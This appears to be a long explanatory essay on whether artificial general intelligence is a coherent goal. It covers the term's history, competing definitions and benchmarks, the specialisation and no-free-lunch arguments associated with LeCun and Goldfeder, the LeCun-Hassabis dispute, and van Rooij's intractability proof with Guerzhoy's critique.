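# Whether artificial general intelligence is a coherent goal, and the hopes and fears attached to it

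## What artificial general intelligence means and what is disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do many kinds of tasks, with its ability usually judged against that of humans. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. Several leading AI companies name AGI as their goal, and expectations about it influence investment and government policy. Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI and whether anyone can build it, and some think the term does not refer to anything.

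### From the founders' aim to a company mission

The aim predates the term "artificial general intelligence". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for money to spend a summer finding out how machines could use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve problems that only humans could then solve. They wrote that the main obstacle was programming rather than hardware, because nobody yet knew how to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

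Mitchell (2024), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls that Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person and be able to grease a car and tell a joke. Over the following decades, researchers instead built narrow systems such as speech recognisers and IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else.

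Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology. He meant systems that would match the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Few people noticed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) says that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001. He was suggesting a title for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel dates the exchange to "2002 or so" and adds that the working title had been "Real AI", which he thought too provocative. He also rejected "strong AI", partly because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and partly because the philosopher John Searle had already used the phrase for a thesis about machines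 having minds.

Goertzel liked that "artificial general intelligence" echoed the "g factor", the general factor that psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But he admitted that "general" was a problematic word. He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, though some are more general than others. Critics of the term often attack the idea of total generality, which Goertzel, its chief promoter, never claimed for it.

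For some years, a small group with its own conferences worked under the name AGI. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, called the name "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), because it divided researchers into those with a serious aim and those supposedly wasting their time on games. Work on games later helped advance the whole field.

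Companies then adopted the term. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) reported that OpenAI wrote it into its charter in 2018, DeepMind put it into its vision statement, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has the same goal. The definition also became narrower. Minsky's machine was supposed to grease a car, but robots proved much harder to build than chess programs, and Mitchell describes how researchers limited the definition to "cognitive tasks". Some companies have since narrowed it further, to work that earns money.

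Even a single company can define AGI inconsistently. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which differs from the definition in its charter. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the company's most recent statement of its aims, keeps AGI as the mission and also mentions "truly general AI" and superintelligence, but doesn't define any of the three.

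### What the main definitions require

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of artificial general intelligence by two criteria. The first is whether a system can do tasks or can learn to do them. The second is scope, which ranges from everything computable, to everything humans can do, to the most important human activities, often meaning paid work.

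The split between doing and learning goes back to the founders of AI. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) reports that Minsky thought of AI as making machines perform tasks that would take intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, according to a later paraphrase, thought the machine should handle tasks it had never seen and that nobody had prepared it for. A large enough collection of specialised programs might meet Minsky's definition but would not meet McCarthy's.

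OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what systems do and by the economic value of that work, reserving the term for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. This definition is appealing because wages and output can serve as measures. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. They add that a system produces economic value only once somebody uses it, so a law against using a machine could keep it from counting as AGI however able it was.

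Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a grid instead of a single threshold for AGI. The columns separate narrow systems from general ones, which can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows rank systems by how well they perform compared with people.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
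| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

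A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging because, although they wrote short essays at the Competent level, they did worse on most other tasks. The percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. Autonomy, which is part of the OpenAI definition, has a separate scale here, so a system can rate as very capable even if it acts only on request. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most earlier writers had in mind.

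The grid measures breadth only coarsely, even though it is part of a proposal about generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that the grid has only two values for breadth, narrow and general, and that they proposed five levels based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass.

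*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. It lists ten areas of ability, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. The list is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each area counts for ten per cent of the total, and 100% means AGI; GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. The standard is one educated person rather than the combined expertise of all educated people, and it leaves out motor skills and specialised professional know-how, so a machine could reach 100% and still be unable to do most jobs. The paper calls this human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level AI".

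Google DeepMind's newer framework takes a similar approach. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties and would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, whereas Google DeepMind's 2023 grid uses skilled adults. For programming, the newer sample includes people who have never written a program, and the older grid excludes them. The same machine could therefore look "human-level" by one standard and fall short by the other.

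Chollet's definition is at the learning end. He objects to measuring intelligence by skill because developers can use enough training data or built-in knowledge to push a system to any score on a given task without making it better at anything else. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and so has shown an ability to learn other things, but a chess program's skill is not evidence of that ability. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is the latest version, as of that year, of the benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) that grew out of this idea. It counts the actions a system takes in game-like environments it is facing for the first time. The benchmark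 counts as beaten when an AI needs no more actions than humans do, averaged over environments kept private.

Universal intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments, has the widest scope of these definitions. The line between doing and learning is less sharp than the two axes suggest, because Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the required tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system can store what it has just experienced. The remaining disagreement is over how much efficient learning should count. A system that can do everything but needed enormous resources to learn it is not very intelligent under Chollet's definition, whereas those resources are irrelevant under OpenAI's.

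### Breadth, height and consciousness

Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, whereas superintelligence is ability well above the human level. A pocket calculator far outdoes any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, wrote badly and made constant mistakes, but people could ask them about almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google draws this contrast in Musser and concludes that AGI arrived with those early models. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth without reliability is not enough, so their grid has rows for performance as well as columns for generality.

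The two ideas overlap in the grid, where superintelligence is the cell for systems that are general and also better than every human. The mathematician I. J. Good described the same combination in the 1960s, when he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. *Technological Singularity* quotes his definition. Generality is therefore necessary for superintelligence in this sense, but not sufficient. Goertzel and other early advocates expected machines to pass quickly from general intelligence to superintelligence because they saw nothing special about the human level, but that forecast is not part of what AGI means.

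None of the definitions above requires a machine to be conscious, meaning able to feel or experience anything. Morris and colleagues exclude consciousness because scientists have no agreed way to detect it in a machine. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that one could add a third axis for subjective understanding, but set it aside because it gives engineers nothing to test.

Leaving out consciousness does not settle whether performance alone is enough for intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), pointed to the old counterexample of a look-up table large enough to hold a good answer to every possible question, which would perform perfectly but which nobody would call intelligent. In his view, how a system got its answers is part of the evidence. Most definitions of AGI deliberately ignore this and describe what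 a machine can do, which is what matters for its effects on the world. Someone who thinks intelligence is a kind of process can therefore accept every test result and still deny that the machine is intelligent.

### Four questions in one

When people ask whether AGI is a coherent goal, they may be asking any of four things:

1. Does the phrase have a consistent meaning?
2. Can such a thing exist?
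3. Could we tell when we had it?
4. Is it a good thing to aim at?

Different evidence bears on each, and people on opposite sides are often answering different ones.

The term AGI can be meaningful even though its definitions compete, because each definition could be clear on its own. But a claim that AGI has arrived, or never will, is incomplete without a definition. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that current systems already have general intelligence. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think it is enough to have clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026) that such claims weaken the original standard, which was flexible competence in unfamiliar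 situations. Their dispute is partly about machines and partly about who may use the word. The same is true of OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was about to.

Whether AGI can exist depends heavily on how broadly "general" is defined. Doing well at every computable task is much harder than doing what an educated adult can do. Several billion people already show that the latter is possible, though not that a machine can do it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects even this narrower idea of general intelligence. "There’s no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American, because different problems require different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly.

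Recognising AGI is a problem of measurement, and even its advocates are cautious about it. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate because many are public, so a system may have seen the answers in training, and because they leave large gaps in the coverage of attention, learning and social cognition. They want secret test items and independent auditors. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to settle claims about AGI, objects that the Levels grid has no fixed procedure for revising its levels or choosing its benchmarks, and that those choices remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it.

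Finally, a goal can be clear, possible and easy to recognise, and still be a bad one. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues against the goal partly on the grounds that talk of AGI has produced controversy in the field instead of shared aims. Someone can also answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. Goldfeder and colleagues would answer no to the question about meaning, because they consider the phrase self-contradictory, but they fully expect machines that learn to outdo humans at anything important.

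### Three arguments from human limits

Much of the scepticism about AGI is based on human limits. According to the specialisation argument, evolution fitted people to a small range of tasks, and they think their intelligence is general only because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. If so, "human-level general intelligence" is a contradiction in terms.

Proponents of the intractability argument accept that a human-like mind is a meaningful goal but deny that anyone can build one. They argue that doing so, whether by training a system on data or by modelling how people think, would take more computation or knowledge than humans could ever have.

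The motive argument attributes the pursuit or fear of AGI to psychological need, such as a refusal to accept death and other human limits, rather than to evidence. Goldfeder and colleagues make a modest claim of this type when they suspect that an "urge for self-flattery" is behind the habit of treating human intelligence as general.

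## The argument that human intelligence is not general

Goldfeder and colleagues presented the fullest version of the specialisation argument in February 2026. One of them, Yann LeCun, is Meta's former chief AI scientist and shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many internal connections). The group objects to the word "general" because people usually explain it by pointing to the human mind.

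### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution fitted humans to the small range of tasks that mattered for their survival.
2. Outside that range, people perform badly however much they practise.
3. People cannot perceive these blind spots, so they mistake their own range for generality.
4. A machine that matched humans would therefore not be general, and "human-level general intelligence" is a contradiction.

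The evidence about evolution comes mainly from Moravec's paradox, an observation from 1988 that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and the reverse. Walking and folding laundry feel effortless to people but are difficult for robots, while computers have long been very good at arithmetic. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a task feels easy to people when it was critical to survival, even if it is complicated. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun says that people once made careers out of filling in tables of logarithms, a job computers now do far better.

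Chess is the main example of poor performance outside the human range. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the best human player in history, but he loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore say that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. LeCun makes the same point with a $30 gadget that can beat its owner. Players do better if they can explore a huge tree of moves and replies, and people have too little memory and speed for that.

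People who call human intelligence general might mean that one educated adult can plan, move around, handle objects and think abstractly. Or they might mean that humanity as a whole is general, because its members can specialise in medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues reject both claims as circular, because their defenders define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans have it.

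The premise about evolution is historically true, but brains can do things that evolution did not select them for. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, told Scientific American that intelligence tests reflect a culture's priorities, and noted that schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which were out of reach a few hundred years ago. Human brains have hardly changed since then, so evolution did not prepare them for either subject.

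The chess example is about how well people perform, but generality is about how many things they can do. Someone who loses to a cheap program can still play chess, and can also learn to cook and drive. Goldfeder and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by saying that people cannot adapt to many tasks "at a high level", which they judge against the best machines. But this standard makes superintelligence part of what "general" means. They also mention echolocation, which some blind people do learn by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, though they are much less precise than bats.

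The claim about blind spots is too strong, because LeCun's examples are all things that people know they do badly, which is why they built machines to do them. A weaker claim still holds, namely that how easy a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it is.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also use a mathematical argument that applies to machines as well as people. David Wolpert proved a no-free-lunch theorem for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved another for search and optimisation in 1997. LeCun cites these theorems when he says in *Learning Abstractions* that "there can never be a completely general intelligence".

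In its simplest form, the theorem for learning concerns a finite set of inputs, each labelled yes or no. A learner sees the labels of some inputs and predicts the rest. Every learner's average accuracy on the unseen inputs, taken over all possible labellings with equal weight, is exactly one half.

Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C. The learner sees that A is "yes" and has to predict B and C, so four combinations remain possible. The table gives the number of correct predictions for three learners.

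| True labels of B and C | Copies the seen label (predicts yes, yes) | Reverses the seen label (predicts no, no) | Predicts yes, no |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| no, no | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any other method also averages one correct prediction out of two. But if the learner knows that all three labels are equal, only the top row is possible, and copying gets both predictions right. Copying also does better than reversing if the top row is just more likely than the others. If the top row has a probability of one half and the other rows one sixth each, copying averages 1.33 correct predictions and reversing averages 0.67.

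According to the reference site *No Free Lunch Theorems*, an algorithm's success depends on how closely the probabilities it assigns to different rules, after seeing the data, match the actual probabilities of those rules. A learner therefore needs some assumption about the world, which researchers call an inductive bias. The theorem does not establish how narrow that assumption must be.

Wolpert (2020), who discovered the theorems, writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that they matter because of what they reveal about cases where some problems are more likely than others. He does not treat the equal weighting as a description of the world. He discusses cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several algorithms on data held back from training and choosing the best. Averaged over all problems, choosing the worst would do equally well. Preferring the best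 therefore rests on an assumption about which problems occur, and Wolpert says nobody has formalised that assumption.

### Real problems have structure in common

One candidate for that assumption is simplicity. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a typical record of a million coin tosses needs a program about as long as the record itself.

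Almost all possible data resemble the coin tosses. Of all strings of *n* binary digits, programs at least *k* digits shorter can produce at most a fraction 2^(1−k), so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by eleven or more digits. Giving every labelling equal weight therefore means testing learners almost entirely on noise, which has no pattern to learn.

Goldblum and colleagues checked whether real data are like this. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables on various subjects, and most of the labels shrank far below the size that random labels would need. They then turned tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into images in which each pixel stood for one column, and gave these to convolutional networks, which are designed for pictures and treat neighbouring pixels as related. The networks predicted the labels well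 even though neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this to the networks' preference for simple rules, whatever the subject.

They found the same preference in language models. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as the formulas behind them became more complex, and the effect was stronger in its larger versions. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random settings tended to produce simple sequences. They conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in debates about how much to build into a learner.

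This is a strong reply to the claim that mathematics rules out broad learners, but it doesn't show that one learner can do everything people want. The experiments concern prediction, and planning or controlling a robot may be harder to handle with the same learner. Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input and so cannot carry out many simple algorithms.

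Another argument from Goldfeder and colleagues does not assume that all problems are equally likely. A system with finite energy has less for each task as it takes on more tasks, and the amount per task approaches zero as the number of tasks approaches infinity. Their main example of what specialization can achieve is AlphaFold, which its developers designed specifically to predict protein structures. They argue that tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry should be done by different AI systems.

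The energy argument depends on the assumption that effort spent on one task does little for the others. If tasks share structure, learning one can reduce the effort needed to learn another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, but point out that training on several tasks can also make a model worse at some of them, an effect called negative transfer. They add that some large models handle a wide range of tasks by sending each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. Even with this internal specialisation, the whole model is still one system that can do many things.

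### LeCun and Hassabis

The argument became a public quarrel in December 2025, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that general intelligence does not exist and that the concept makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said, citing chess and Go as evidence.

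Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains are "extremely general". He accepted the no-free-lunch theorem's implication that, in practice, any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it is learning, but his claim was about what the architecture of a general system could do in principle.

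Hassabis appealed to the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step computation. He argued that a general system could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. He also responded to the chess example. Carlsen has finite memory and limited time for each move, so he may not play perfectly, but people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

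Goldfeder and colleagues replied in their 2026 paper that they had not confused universal intelligence with general intelligence. They define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in all computable environments, and they take Hassabis's general intelligence to mean adapting to any computable task given time and resources. They think humans have neither. They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, but say that even if it were, people's finite memory, time and attention would limit them to a tiny part of the space of possible problems.

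They are right that Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines proves little. A home computer from the 1980s would also be a Turing machine if it had unlimited memory, and nobody considers it generally intelligent. Being able to run any program is different from being able to learn the right one from experience. The physicist David Deutsch makes a bolder appeal to universality, arguing that people can in principle explain anything that has an explanation.

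But the rejoinder uses a standard that every physical system fails. Writing out in full a rule that takes the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and returns a yes or a no would take 2^100 entries, or about 10^30, far more than any computer can store. Any finite system can therefore use only rules with much shorter descriptions, and these are a tiny fraction of the total. By this count a thermostat, a human and the machines that Goldfeder and colleagues hope to build are all extremely narrow. The count doesn't explain why a person can do so much more than a thermostat, and that difference is what most people mean by generality. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is better evidence, because it concerns what people have managed to do with limited brains.

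### Objections that do not depend on evolution

Alison Gopnik, who called AGI "a very good marketing slogan" in Scientific American, argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because abilities can interfere with each other. Her objection counts against a single all-purpose faculty, but it has less force against a machine that combines several abilities and switches between them, which most definitions of AGI would allow.

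The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence makes no sense without a goal. He defines it as the ability to use information to reach a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy, he notes, can be clever for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and expects better and better gadgets instead of AGI. He accepts the general factor of intelligence as a statistic but compares it to horsepower, which sums up a car's performance without explaining how the car moves.

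Pinker is right that a strategy is intelligent only in relation to a goal, but the same mind can pursue many goals. A good basketball player, for example, would also know how to lose on purpose. Legg and Hutter's definition of universal intelligence already accounts for this dependence on goals and environments. It gives simpler environments more weight, so the no-free-lunch theorem does not imply that all agents score equally under it.

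LeCun wants to drop the term AGI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, keeps the term but argues in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that humans don't have general intelligence. He counts an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Humans don't meet this definition because there are tasks that no human can learn, so "human-level AI" and "AGI" mean different things. By this definition, a machine with general intelligence would be superintelligent.

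In one illustration, someone rearranges the fibres of the optic nerve at random. The brain would receive the same information as before, but it probably could not learn to see again, because its visual areas rely on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. The convolutional networks that Goldblum and colleagues trained on tables handled a much milder version of this problem. The illustration is good evidence that human vision relies on assumptions about its input, but it does not show that human reasoning is equally rigid.

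Yampolskiy's conclusion follows from the definition, but the definition may exclude machines as well. In one textbook version of the no-free-lunch theorem, every learner fails on some task that another learner, better suited to it, gets completely right. If learning means learning from a limited number of examples, no agent can learn everything that other agents can, and nothing could be an AGI by this definition.

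### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues judge existing definitions of AGI by three tests. A definition should be feasible, meaning that a system could meet it at least in theory. It should be consistent, so a definition that claims generality must describe something really general. It should also be assessable, with a clear measure of progress. They find that every definition they consider fails at least one test. The last column of this table gives an assessment of each verdict.

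| Definition of AGI or intelligence | Verdict of Goldfeder and colleagues | Does the verdict hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the mental versatility and skill of a well-educated adult | Inconsistent, because human cognition is not general | Only if "general" means unlimited |
| Hassabis: nearly any cognitive task that humans can do | Inconsistent, because it covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones | Only if "general" means unlimited |
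| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks | Inconsistent, because Chollet calls human cognition general only "in a limited sense" | No, because Chollet states the limit openly |
| Morris and colleagues: a wide range of tasks at or above human level | Infeasible with finite resources | No, because people already do each of these tasks |
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in all computable environments | Infeasible with finite resources | Yes for a system that must do well in all of them; less so for a scale that compares systems |
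| OpenAI: better than humans at most economically valuable work | Not assessable, because the set of tasks keeps growing | Partly, because testers could fix a list for a given year |

The paper lists OpenAI's definition twice. The other entry wrongly credits it to Morris and colleagues and rejects it as inconsistent, because economically valuable tasks are only a subset of all tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues note that they give only one failure for each definition, though some fail in several ways.

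The charge of inconsistency depends on reading "general" as "unlimited", which is not how people normally use the word. A general store, for example, sells many kinds of goods but not every kind. Ben Goertzel, who promoted the term AGI, had already said that no real system would be totally general. "Human-level general intelligence" is a contradiction if it means competence at everything computable, but it makes sense if it means competence across the range of things people do.

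Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a replacement for AGI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, because the number of possible skills is unbounded and they could never all be tested. They acknowledge that the idea is close to Chollet's, but they refuse to call it general and don't want to measure progress against human performance.

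SAI has trouble with the same tests. Speed of learning can be measured only on particular tasks, so somebody has to choose the tasks and decide how to weigh slow progress on one against fast progress on another. The definition includes non-human tasks only if they have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues admit they have not defined. Testing for SAI would therefore raise much the same problem that they find in OpenAI's definition.

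Switching from doing to learning also does not make SAI feasible by itself, because the no-free-lunch theorem is about learning and so limits adaptation as much as performance. SAI covers only tasks humans can do and other useful tasks, so the theorem does not rule it out, and a similar restriction makes human-level AGI possible. Requiring adaptation is easier in one respect, since a system might be able to learn any of a thousand skills without having room to hold them all at once. In other respects SAI is the more ambitious goal, because it has to surpass humans at any task they can do, whereas the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues requires a machine to match one educated adult, and only in mental skills.

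### Whether the dispute is about a word

The two sides agree that machines can match people. LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* that he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and adds that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and said that his group at Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence". He has since also used "artificial super intelligence", and SAI is the latest of these names. The specialisation argument therefore gives no reason to think that AGI, in the sense of human-level AI, is impossible.

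Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the words matter because they define the goal of a whole field. If researchers believe humans are general, they may aim only to copy humans and neglect useful things that no human can do. This is a reasonable worry about priorities, but the best evidence against it is AlphaFold, which Goldfeder and colleagues themselves use as an example of successful specialisation. DeepMind developed it, and DeepMind's stated aim is AGI.

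Goldfeder and colleagues also disagree with much of the industry about methods. They favour systems that learn from unlabelled data and build a world model, which predicts how a situation will change after an action. They distrust language models that produce text one piece at a time, because small errors accumulate. If each piece has a probability *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* pieces are all right is (1 − e)^n. If *e* is one in a thousand, that chance is 37 per cent after a thousand pieces and less than 0.01 per cent after ten thousand. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system never corrects them. LeCun himself describes newer systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best, though he no longer counts these as pure language models.

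This preference for world models does not follow from the claim that humans are specialised. Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in January that Hassabis, who defends the idea of general intelligence, agreed with LeCun that today's language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and said that current systems were "nowhere near" it. The two sounded further apart later in the year, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, which reported LeCun's view that current language models are not intelligent at all. He reserves the word for solving new problems without prior training. Part of that disagreement is again about a definition, but researchers can test how well a system handles new problems.

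Whether to build one broad system or many specialists is also an engineering question that experiments could help answer. Researchers could give a single system and a group of specialists the same total data and computing power, then compare them on each task. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the specialists to win unless the broad system develops specialised parts of its own. That exception makes their prediction hard to refute, because they could attribute any win by the broad system to such parts.

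## The argument that human minds are too limited to build a general one

LeCun and Hassabis disagree about the word "general", but both expect machines to match people one day. Supporters of the intractability argument do not expect this, because they think the task requires more computation or knowledge than is feasible. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and several co-authors tried to prove this for machines that learn from data. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued that nobody can model the brain well enough to reproduce what it does.

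### An engineer with perfect data

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like machine by training it on examples of human behaviour. The examples contain no errors, and the engineer can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The proof also assumes that human cognition is a kind of computation, so some program that behaves like a human must exist, and the difficulty is finding one in a reasonable time.

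Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b*, both written as strings of binary digits, and *n* is the greatest length of a situation. Out of all possible behaviours *B*, a smaller set *B_s* is human-like in situation *s*. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as 1/*n*². For example, if one behaviour in a hundred is human-like, situations are 100 digits long and the margin is 1/*n*², a program would pass if it behaved like a human 1.01 per cent of the time. The method also needs only a similarly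 small probability of finding such a program, so the engineer can fail on most attempts.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case of it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For an input of size *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30. Increasing the input's size by one doubles the second number. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Dr. Ingenia's problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP that was still unproven in mid-2026.

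The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has a source of binary strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, although the two possibilities are so far apart. The rest of the proof has five steps:

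1. Suppose that some method solves Dr. Ingenia's problem quickly.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give the method its strings as "situations" and its labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the resulting program on fresh strings, repeat the whole process many times, and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly have found one that beats guessing. If not, no program it finds can do so.
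5. The best program's score therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. The supposed method cannot exist.

It follows that no fast method can learn to beat chance on every source of examples that some small program fits. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude much more, writing that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that systems which seem human are "decoys" that go wrong in exponentially many situations. They apply the same conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They went further still in public. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, van Rooij called the pursuit of AGI "a fool's errand", and Olivia Guest said that natural resources would run out long before anyone got close.

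### Arbitrary behaviour and human behaviour

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that these conclusions don't follow from the theorem, because the examples change during the argument. At first they are records of what humans do, but in the proof they can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, because the method has to work for every case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Human behaviour is far more orderly than many such sources. Records of human chess, for instance, contain almost no illegal moves.

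A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards from the output, is easy to run but practically impossible to learn from examples. Dr. Ingenia's method would fail if it had to learn functions like this. But computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are unlearnable, and Guerzhoy notes that nobody has shown human behaviour to be one of them.

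He also shows that the proof would rule out learning that is known to be possible. The proof does not depend on the examples being human behaviour, so one could replace them with the photographs and labels of ImageNet, a large collection used to test image recognition. The same reasoning would then imply that learning the labels is intractable, yet neural networks have done it well since 2012. A defender could reply that ImageNet photographs have a limited size, whereas intractability concerns how the computation required grows with the size of the input. Guerzhoy's simpler example avoids this objection. Learning to separate bright images from dark ones is easy however large the images are, and the proof would rule that out too.

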